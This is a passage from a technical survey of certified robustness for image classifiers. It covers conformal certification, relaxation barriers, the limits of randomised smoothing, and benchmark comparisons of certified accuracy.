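ProxC, a method by Zargarbashi and colleagues, has a guarantee that accounts for the attacker's alteration. It builds on conformal risk control, a general technique for keeping a program's average error rate on future inputs below a chosen limit.

Suppose a program approves an input if some score is above a threshold λ. Raising λ can only reduce the number of wrong approvals. The user collects n calibration inputs, counts the wrong approvals at each λ, and chooses the lowest λ for which

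(number of wrong approvals + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 499 calibration inputs and α = 5%, this is the lowest threshold with at most 24 wrong approvals.

The method assumes that the calibration inputs and the future input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. If the user already had the future input and chose λ so that at most 5% of all 500 inputs were wrong approvals, the chance that the future input was one of them would be at most 5%, because it is equally likely to be any of the 500. In practice the user cannot check the future input, so the formula adds 1 to count it as an error in advance. This can only make the threshold stricter, so the 5% limit still holds.

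The argument holds no matter how the program computes its score. But it fails if the source changes, for example because a camera is replaced, or if the calibration inputs were part of the network's training data.

### How ProxC allows for an attacker

ProxC replaces the full smoothing certificate with a test that adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the input if the network's score for the predicted class is above λ. Its marginal guarantee limits the rate of false approvals, meaning approvals of inputs whose class an attacker has changed.

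Counting false approvals during calibration would require knowing for which inputs an attacker could change the prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this by running the full smoothing certificate on each calibration input. If the certificate holds, no alteration within the radius r can change the predicted class, so a false approval is impossible. They treat the other inputs as vulnerable and count an error whenever the simple test approves one. This overestimates the error rate, since some of these inputs are robust. Calibration needs no labels, because it only checks whether the prediction can change.

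The attacker's alteration breaks exchangeability: only the clean original comes from the same source as the calibration inputs. Here the smoothing theorem helps again. If the simple test approves noisy copies of the clean input with probability p, it approves noisy copies of any input within a distance r with probability at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

ProxC therefore calibrates to a stricter rate, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), so that the rate is still at most α after the worst alteration. The formula is for a single input, but it also holds for the average over inputs because its curve bends downwards. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the stricter rate is 1.6% at radius 0.25 and 0.41% at radius 0.5.

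This limits the radii that ProxC can handle. Since the formula for λ adds 1 to the number of errors, a rate of 0.41% requires at least 244 calibration inputs even if the test makes no errors. At radius 0.75 the rate would be about 0.08%, which requires about 1,200 inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500 inputs, and the standard version of ProxC approved nothing at radius 0.75.

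### What ProxC saves on ImageNet

In the main ImageNet experiment, the full certificate used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. The radius was 0.14 and α was 5%.

| Method | Images certified | Runs to certify | Total runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, then the full certificate if ProxC rejects | 72.35% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

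The certification step takes one run and choosing the class takes 50, so the total number of runs falls by a factor of 39. Another version, ProxC-A, uses one noisy copy both to choose the class and to approve it. It needs only one run in total, but the class it returns is random.

Sending rejected images to the full certificate recovers the images that ProxC alone misses, but reduces the saving to a factor of 2.4. The saving is smaller still at larger radii, where ProxC rejects more images. At radius 0.5, ProxC rejects 75% of images and the saving is a factor of 1.3.

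This combined version certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than the full certificate does, which is exactly the measured error rate of ProxC. The simple test approved these extra images and the full certificate would not have. Some of them may be robust, but that is unproven. The combined guarantee therefore still applies only to the average over future inputs, even though many of the individual approvals come from the full certificate.

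### When the attacker chooses the inputs

A guarantee that averages over future inputs protects a system only if the attacker cannot influence which inputs arrive. Suppose one kind of road sign makes up 4% of the images a system receives, and the system approves every altered picture of it. If the system makes no other errors, its false-approval rate is 4%, which is within a 5% limit. But an attacker who submits only altered pictures of this sign succeeds every time.

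Zargarbashi and colleagues state this restriction explicitly. The attacker may alter each input in the worst possible way but may not control the distribution of the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, they found that errors vary between classes. At radius 0.12, about 12% of the approved pictures of cats and deer lacked support from the full certificate, compared with 3.8% for ships, so an attacker who knew this would choose cats or deer.

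One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class. This requires much more data, because each class needs enough calibration inputs of its own. At radius 0.25 the minimum is 62 per class, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need at least 62,000. Even then, the guarantee would cover only groups the designer had thought of, and an attacker could look for a vulnerable group within a class.

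The guarantee also applies only to a single submission with fresh noise, not to repeated attempts. If the simple test approves a particular altered input on 5% of noisy copies, an attacker who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one approval.

### Robustness to random changes

All the methods above aim to protect against the worst alteration within a given set, even if their guarantees are incomplete. "Probabilistic robustness" instead limits the share of randomly drawn alterations that cause an error, so a model can do extremely well by this standard and still be easy to attack.

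Consider a model that adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and returns "day" if the total is above some threshold. Suppose a picture's total exceeds the threshold by 952 brightness steps. Now change every value by a random amount, drawn independently and uniformly between −8 and 8 steps. Most of the changes cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of

(8/√3)·√3072 = 256 steps,

so a fall of 952 is about 3.72 standard deviations, which has a probability of roughly 0.01%. The model passes for 99.99% of random alterations.

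An attacker can lower every value by one step, an eighth of what the random test allowed. The total then falls by 3,072 and the model returns "night". More random testing would not reveal the problem. About 69,000 random alterations without an error would show, with 99.9% confidence, that fewer than 0.01% of such alterations are harmful, but an attack that always succeeds could still exist.

Randomised smoothing can turn the same kind of measurement into a certificate, but only for the smoothed classifier. If the base classifier assigns the same class to 99.99% of copies of an input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 3.72σ at that input.

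One tool in the 2025 verifier competition offered a conformal method with only probabilistic guarantees, so a positive answer from that method is weaker than a proof from a sound deterministic verifier.

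## Theorems on what each kind of certificate cannot achieve

Some failures to certify an input disappear with more computing time, but others affect a whole family of methods and remain after any improvement within it. Researchers have proved such limits for certificates based on relaxations, and for smoothing when the attacker's changes are measured in ℓ∞ distance.

### The convex relaxation barrier

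Interval bounds, CROWN and DeepPoly all handle neurons one at a time, replacing the graph of each ReLU with a convex region that depends only on the limits l and u of the neuron's input. For an undecided ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method of this kind can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron. In the two-neuron example network, that program gives a lower bound of 0.125 on the margin, so no method of this kind can prove the true minimum of 0.15.

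Dual methods face the same limit, even though they keep the exact ReLU. They replace the equations linking the layers with weighted penalties, which gives a valid lower bound for any choice of weights. The layers then separate, and each neuron contributes an expression a·y + b·h to minimise, where y is its input and h = ReLU(y). A linear expression reaches its minimum over the triangle at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so minimising over the exact graph gives the same result as minimising over the triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that dual methods face the same limit for other common activation functions too.

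To see whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed the optimal bounds on real networks. This meant solving a linear program for almost every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over 1,000 machines. The table shows results for two small networks that classify handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Misclassified under attack | Not proved by exact verifier | Not proved by optimal relaxation | Not proved by fast relaxation |
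|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On relaxation bounds | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network, the optimal relaxation closed less than a fifth of the gap between the fast relaxation and the attack. The exact verifier did much better, but left about 18% of the images unsettled at its one-hour time limit. The barrier had little effect on the other network, because training had adapted its weights to proofs by relaxation.

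### A simple function that defeats the triangle

The barrier concerns a given network, so one might hope to avoid it by computing the same function with a different network. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that this is impossible even for the larger of two numbers. The obvious network is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both range from 0 to 1, the triangle's upper line gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. The bound on the output is then 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

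The proof covers every finite ReLU network that computes this function. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, so some point on the line x = y has a neighbourhood in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Within this neighbourhood, the network can collapse to a linear term plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds, and the collapsed network has the same fault as the obvious network.

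With a single input variable, the relaxations differ more. Every monotone piecewise linear function can be computed by some network for which interval bounds are exact. With DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation, the same is also true of every convex piecewise linear function, and with a relaxation that treats all neurons of a layer jointly, it is true of every piecewise linear function.

These results concern exact bounds on every possible box of inputs. A robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, so a small error in that bound is often harmless.

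### Relaxing more of the network at once

One way past the barrier is to relate each neuron to all of its inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, developed a relaxation of this kind. In the example network, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) satisfies

h2 ≤ x1 − 0.25·x2 − 0.15

everywhere in the square. Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of −0.5·x1 + 1.375·x2 + 0.225, whose minimum over the square is 0.15, the exact answer. On their test networks, a fast algorithm using such inequalities outperformed the best possible method behind the barrier.

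Multi-neuron relaxations go further and enclose several neurons in one convex region. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even the tightest region around a whole layer is not always enough. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

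The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every allowed input. The input (−1, −1) produces u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces u = (0, 2). Any convex region containing both values of u also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0, although no allowed input produces that point. Relaxing the later layers separately cannot remove it, so the lower bound is at most 0. Increasing the weights in the last layer can make the error arbitrarily large.

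Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove this limitation. Mao and colleagues show this by adding layers that pass their input on unchanged. For any fixed fraction below 100%, they add enough of these that no group containing that fraction of the layers spans the part of the network that causes the limitation. A convex region around all the layers together would give exact bounds, but finding it amounts to solving the original problem.

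Every ReLU network has an equivalent network that the whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The proof constructs it by clipping the output to its true range, which must already be known, so the construction is no use as an algorithm for finding that range.

Branch-and-bound avoids the barrier because it bounds many parts separately instead of using one convex region, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

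Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of parts that branch-and-bound needs. Mao and colleagues compared whole-layer and single-neuron relaxations in versions of branch-and-bound that continue until their bounds are guaranteed to be exact. The worst-case number of parts was never larger with the whole-layer relaxation, and in one example it was exponentially smaller. But each part takes more work to bound with the whole-layer relaxation, and a robustness verifier can drop a part as soon as its bound is positive, so the comparison does not show which version would be faster in practice.

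### Two theorems about intervals that seem to conflict

Interval analysis is the loosest of these relaxations, but Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that its interval bounds on every box are within the tolerance of the function's true range. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a fine grid. It clips each slice's output to the slice's height, so interval errors cannot accumulate across slices.

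Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, then proved an impossibility result with only three data points. The points −2, 0 and 2 on a line have the labels negative, positive and negative. The function 1 − |x| classifies each of them correctly at every distance below 1. A natural network for it is

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For inputs between −r and r, interval analysis allows both ReLUs to equal r at once, although one of them is always zero. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so interval analysis can certify the middle point only up to a radius of 0.5.

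Other networks do better, but interval bounds cannot certify any ReLU network at all three points for every radius below 1. If they could, the network's output would have to change sign at −1 and 1, so it would be zero at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same output at both ends of an interval, the interval bounds on some strictly smaller interval inside it include that output. Here the smaller interval lies within some radius below 1 of the middle point, and its bounds include zero, so the certificate at that radius fails.

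The theorems are compatible because the approximation theorem allows the network to depend on the radius. It guarantees a network that intervals can certify for a radius of 0.99, and another, generally larger one for 0.999. The impossibility theorem shows only that no single network can be certified this way for every radius up to 1.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as explaining the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. This is hard to accept given the approximation theorem, because stopping slightly short of the midpoint would make little difference on a real dataset. Network size and the difficulty of training are more plausible causes of the gap. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the approximation theorem to most common activation functions, but the known constructions are exponentially large.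 They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists.

The depth of a network also affects what intervals can certify. Mirman and colleagues proved that if a network has only one hidden layer, intervals cannot certify it at radius r on all of a row of ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. For a radius of 0.5, that is 9 points. The slope must change each time the label does, and the interval errors from the neurons that change it build up towards one end of the row.

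### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The limits on smoothing come from how ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are related. If an attacker changes each of an image's n colour values by ε, the change has an ℓ∞ size of ε and an ℓ2 length of ε√n. The largest ℓ∞ ball covered by an ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore has radius R/√n.

| Image | Colour values | ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 | Largest ℓ∞ radius inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 |
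|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | up to 0.88 | 9.1/255 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | up to 1.74 | 4.6/255 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | up to 12.2 | 0.66/255 |

On the largest image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 does not guarantee safety even against changing every colour value by one brightness step. Gaussian smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, so certifying a radius of 12.2 would require σ of about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

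Conversion in the other direction also gives a weak certificate. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value.

### Why different noise does not help

Cohen and colleagues left open whether some other noise distribution might suit ℓ∞ better than Gaussian noise. A simple base classifier shows the difficulty. Suppose it compares the average colour value with a threshold, like the earlier "day" and "night" model. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value changes the average by about σ/√n, while an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower it by ε. The vote changes once ε reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√n, which is exactly the converted Gaussian radius. Other independent noise of the same strength gives almost the same result, because the average of many independent values is close to Gaussian.

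*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise that is independent across coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the input dimension. Gaussian noise has close to the best possible dependence on n within this class.

Noise that moved all pixels together would hide a change in average brightness. But an attacker could then raise half the pixels and lower the rest, and the noise would not hide that at all. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a limit for every noise distribution, including correlated ones. If the noise protects all base classifiers at ℓ∞ radius ε, its typical size on 99% of the pixels must be at least a constant times

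ε√n·√(1 − δ)/δ,

where δ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, reached a similar limit for methods that use only the frequencies of the predicted classes under noise. Such methods cannot achieve useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√n when n is large.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise will eventually obscure the image. This conclusion is less certain than the theorem, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. Averaging 7 × 7 blocks of pixels turns an image 224 pixels wide with σ = 3.2 into one 32 pixels wide with σ of about 0.46, which a classifier can often still recognise. With such averaging, higher resolution need not reduce the ℓ∞ radius, though it does not increase it.

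The three theorems do not rule out methods that use more information about the base classifier than its votes. They also do not imply that ℓ2 radii shrink with dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an ℓ2 limit of 5/√n times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√n, so the limit is roughly 5σ regardless of the dimension n.

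### How the field divided

These results help explain why researchers mostly use different methods for the two distances. Bound propagation starts from a separate range for each input value, which is what an ℓ∞ ball is, so it avoids the factor of √n. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing with this noise certifies ℓ2 balls. Smoothing also scales to ImageNet, which made it attractive for ℓ2 work. Lipschitz networks built from orthogonal layers also suit ℓ2 distance, since those layers preserve ℓ2 length.

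### Adaptive smoothing for ℓ∞

Adaptive smoothing is meant to reduce the number of pixels that count. It draws one noisy copy of the whole image and uses it to select at most k of the n colour values, for example those showing a face. It then draws a noisy copy of only the selected values and classifies the image from both copies. The final prediction is a majority vote over many such pairs.

With noise levels σ1 and σ2, the prediction is constant for every ℓ∞ change of size ε that satisfies

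ε·√(n/σ1² + k/σ2²) < Φ⁻¹(pA).

Each term is the squared length of the attacker's change in one of the two copies, measured relative to the noise. The selection depends on the image only through the first noisy copy, which the formula already includes. This avoids the flaw in earlier methods that chose the noise level directly from the unprotected input.

Suppose the selection keeps a tenth of the values and σ1 is 1. Then σ2 can be as low as 0.18 and, for the same pA, the guarantee still matches that of ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5. The important part of the image becomes much clearer, which should raise pA. If the selection kept everything, σ2 would have to be 0.58, and the first copy would have helped little.

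The dependence on n remains, because the first copy covers the whole image. Even if the second copy did not reduce ε at all, ε could not exceed σ1Φ⁻¹(pA)/√n. For a 224 × 224 colour image with σ1 = 1 and 100,000 pairs, this limit is about 2.5/255.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead proposes projecting inputs onto a fixed space of fewer dimensions and adding the noise there. Changes outside that space then do not affect the prediction. But a uniform change in brightness can lie almost entirely inside it, so projection alone does not remove the factor of √n.

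### Robust classifiers beyond the reach of a method

Each of these theorems relies on a hard case constructed for a method, and that case often includes a robust classifier. The function 1 − |x| is robust at all three of Mirman and colleagues' points at every radius below 1, but the interval proof of its robustness fails. Mirman and colleagues also show that a robust network with one hidden layer exists for any finite set of labelled points on a line. The limits on smoothing likewise concern the worst base classifier with the observed votes, not the one in use.

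Salman and colleagues point out that their barrier need not prevent certified training from succeeding, since training can find networks on which loose bounds are accurate enough. The approximation theorem supports this by showing that if a complete verifier can prove an accurate network robust with some margin, there is another network, about as accurate, that interval bounds can certify.

A proof that no robust classifier exists would have to be about the data, not the method. For example, if two images of different classes are less than 2r apart, their balls of radius r overlap, and no classifier can be correct throughout both. The limits above do not rely on such an overlap.

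## Benchmark measurements of certified accuracy and computing cost

On standard image benchmarks, randomised smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz networks except at the smallest ℓ2 radii. Certified training with interval bounds does best at the larger of the two common ℓ∞ radii. Smoothing needs far more computation because each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate.

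The table below compares published results for the different methods. Hu and colleagues report the LipNeXt scores. Sun and colleagues report the scores for Dual Randomized Smoothing, which selects a noise level for each image, and also reran the denoised smoothing of Carlini and colleagues. For ℓ∞ distance, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained six certified-training methods in *CTBENCH* with the same code, network design and verifier. The table lists one of these, MTL-IBP. Clean accuracy for a smoothed classifier is the share of images it classifies correctly without abstaining. The radii 0.14 and 0.42 are rounded from 36/255 and 108/255.

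| Method | Dataset | Distance and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Runs per certificate | Parameters | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 | 2 billion | none |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | 2 billion | none |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.25 (2022) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 10,000 | 857 million | 0.001 |
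| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 (rerun) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 | 857 million | 0.001 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 10,000 in each of two stages | 857 million plus a small selector | 0.001 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 74.0% | 48.0% | 10,000 in each of two stages | 857 million plus a small selector | 0.001 |
| LipNeXt with generated data | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 1 | 512 million | none |
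| LipNeXt with generated data | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1 | 512 million | none |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.25 (rerun) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 10,000 | 137 million | 0.001 |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 78.8% | 64.4% | varies, up to 1,000 seconds | seven-layer network | none |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.3% | 35.4% | varies, up to 1,000 seconds | seven-layer network | none |

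### ImageNet

LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at radius 0.5. Any certificate for radius 0.5 also holds at radius 0.14, so their system certifies at least 71.1% at the smaller radius, about 30 percentage points more than LipNeXt.

Tighter bounds alone would not close this gap. LipNeXt classifies only 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, so it would still be behind even if it could certify all of those correct predictions. At radius 1, its clean accuracy of 41.0% is also below the 52.4% that denoised smoothing certifies. A Lipschitz network would have to become much more accurate to catch up.

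Denoised smoothing benefits from reusing a large diffusion model and a classifier that other researchers had already trained, but smoothing does better even without them. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested networks trained directly on noisy images. With the best-suited noise level, these certified between 49.4% and 55.8% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, and between 37.2% and 44.0% at radius 1, depending on the training method. The lowest scores came from plain training on Gaussian noise, the method Cohen and colleagues used in 2019.

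Zargarbashi and colleagues compared a smoothed ResNet, a common convolutional design, with an older Lipschitz network at radius 0.14. The ResNet certified 56.08% of ImageNet images using 2,000 runs per image, while the Lipschitz network certified 35.0% using one. The 35.0% figure comes from the paper that introduced the Lipschitz network, and the two architectures differ, so some of the gap may not be due to the certification method.

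Smoothing may have scored lower in this comparison because the ResNet used σ = 0.5, which is more noise than a radius as small as 0.14 needs. In the tests of networks trained on Gaussian noise, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy from 57.2% to 66.7% at radius 0 and from 45.8% to 49.4% at radius 0.5. A smaller σ would probably have raised the ResNet's certified accuracy at 0.14 too. However, LipNeXt has since raised the Lipschitz score at this radius by about six points.

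### CIFAR-10

The two methods are much closer on CIFAR-10. Their papers use different test radii, but certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so each method's scores at neighbouring radii bound its accuracy at a radius its paper did not test.

At radius 0.42, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images, even with generated training data. The best fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at the larger radius 0.5, so smoothing is ahead at 0.42. At 72/255, or about 0.28, LipNeXt certifies 68.6%. The best smoothed network in the table of average-radius results certifies 69.1% at 0.25 and 59.3% at 0.5, so its score at 0.28 could be slightly higher or lower than LipNeXt's.

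LipNeXt scores 81.7% at radius 0.14, which is higher than the 81.3% that the best of those networks scores at radius 0. Denoised smoothing classifies 86.6% correctly at radius 0, so it might still match LipNeXt at 0.14. Without generated data, LipNeXt's best score at radius 0.14 is 73.2%.

For ℓ∞ distance, Mao and colleagues used MTL-IBP to reach a certified accuracy of 64.41% at radius 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues later reached 35.84% at 8/255. Scores are lower on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, where MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 27.73% even at the smaller radius of 1/255, with a clean accuracy of 35.97%.

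Smoothing can compete with certified training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but it falls well behind at 8/255. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, so the 65.5% accuracy that Carlini and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds for these changes. That is about one percentage point above MTL-IBP. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The highest smoothing score in the average-radius study at 1.75 is 23.1%, compared with 35% from certified training. The factor of √n in the conversion matters more at the larger ℓ∞ radius because smoothing has low certified accuracy at the resulting ℓ2 radius.

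### What makes scores hard to compare

Extra training data can affect certified accuracy as much as a new architecture, so comparisons between models trained on different data do not isolate the effect of architecture. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, BRONet, a Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% certified accuracy without generated images and 40.7% with them, slightly above the 40.3% that a one-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached without them. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%.

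Small test sets also make the scores less precise. Smoothing is so slow that researchers have mostly tested it on at most 1,000 images, as Hu and colleagues point out. Every ImageNet score for Dual Randomized Smoothing is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with a test set of 500 images. With that many images, a score of 64.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 points. Sampling error could explain why the rerun of denoised smoothing at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5 gave 64.4%, while Carlini and colleagues had reported 67.8%.

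The choice of α has little effect on certified accuracy at small radii. With σ = 0.5 and 1,950 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 0.14 requires about 64.5% of the votes for α = 0.001 and 62.9% for α = 0.05, and few images have vote shares between these two. The choice can matter much more near the largest radius that the number of copies allows. With 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5, that radius is 1.60 for α = 0.001 and 1.72 for α = 0.05, so certified accuracy at radius 1.65 would be zero for α = 0.001 but could be substantial for α = 0.05.

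Researchers also tune separate models for separate radii. Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, so LipNeXt's two ImageNet scores come from different networks. A user who runs both networks on the same image gives up some of the guarantee. The same problem arises when a smoothing paper reports the best σ at each radius.

The single system in Dual Randomized Smoothing is not the strongest at most radii. On ImageNet, its fine-tuned version reached certified accuracies of 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, while unmodified denoised smoothing with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The dual system did better only at radius 2, where it reached 17.0% and the fixed noise level could certify nothing. Sun and colleagues emphasise relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over Multiscale, an earlier method with varying noise, at the three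 smaller radii. These equal 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2, Multiscale was ahead with 25.2%.

The ranking can also change with the radius a paper emphasises. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated data, an almost-orthogonal network called AOL reached 49.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.42, compared with 45.9% for the better LipNeXt model. At radius 0.14, AOL reached 64.0% and LipNeXt up to 73.2%.

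New methods often look better because researchers compare them with poorly tuned older ones. Mao and colleagues found that researchers working on certified training tend to copy scores for competing methods from earlier papers, even when the verifier or its time limit was different. Mao and colleagues also found errors in how existing programs handled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages over a group of training images. They corrected these errors, adjusted the regularisation to reduce overfitting and tuned every method.

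The older methods gained most. At a radius of 2/255, plain interval training rose from 52.85% to 55.99% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP rose from 63.24% to 64.41%, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points. At 8/255, its lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points, which is too small to matter. MTL-IBP has better clean accuracy at that radius, 54.28% compared with 48.51%, so the newer method's main benefit there is that it loses less accuracy on unaltered images.

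### The case against average certified radius

Many smoothing papers summarise a model by its average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting the radius as zero for any image that the model misclassifies or abstains on. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Models with very different curves can have the same average, because very large radii on some images can offset errors on others.

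In the extreme case, a classifier returns the same class for every input. Its predictions on the noisy copies of an input all agree, so its certified radius is the largest that the number of copies allows, and this radius grows without limit as the number increases. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that such a classifier can reach any average certified radius, although it is right only on images of one class.

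They illustrate the effect with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One model always returns the same class. The other gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every image. The table shows the two models' average certified radii; the last row follows from the formulas for the radius.

| Noisy copies | Always the same class | Correct on every image, with 90% of the vote |
|---|---|---|
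| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | about 1.9 | about 1.3 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and the useless model ranks first from 200 copies on. Certified accuracy is a more sensible measure. With 100,000 copies, the second model certifies every image at radius 1 and the first certifies half of them.

A classifier that always predicts the same class can get a high average certified radius on a real dataset. Noise does not affect its predictions, so its certified radius is proportional to the noise level σ. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10% of the test images, its average certified radius with 100,000 noisy copies per image is 0.381·σ. At σ = 2.25 the average is 0.857, higher than any score that Sun and colleagues list for trained networks on CIFAR-10. Researchers normally compare models at the same σ, which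 rules out raising the score by increasing σ, but a high average radius still does not guarantee high accuracy.

Less extreme models can also have a misleadingly high average radius, because the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) rises steeply as pA approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about 0.7σ to the radius. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another image adds about as much, even though this turns a wrong answer into a correct one. A small increase in pA adds nothing below 0.5, and it adds over a thousand times as much near the highest pA that 100,000 sampled copies can certify as it does just above 0.5.

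Training methods with a high average certified radius show the expected pattern. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, plain training on Gaussian noise had an average certified radius of 0.562, while CAT-RS, a more elaborate method, reached 0.757. CAT-RS certified more images at radius 1 (38.5% against 23.7%) but fewer at radius 0 (62.3% against 68.7%). Easy images also influenced its training much more. The average gradient from images with pA above 0.5 was 4.28 times that from other images, compared with 0.45 times for Gaussian training.

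To test whether a preference for easy images was enough to produce high averages, the researchers changed Gaussian training in three ways:

1. After an initial period of training, they discarded the images on which the network did badly under noise.
2. They trained more often on images with large certified radii.
3. They altered the random noise, keeping its length fixed, until the network misclassified the noisy image, so that even easy images continued to affect training.

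The resulting networks had the highest average certified radius of all methods tested on CIFAR-10, with 0.760 at σ = 0.5 and 0.844 at σ = 1. On ImageNet, they achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian training.

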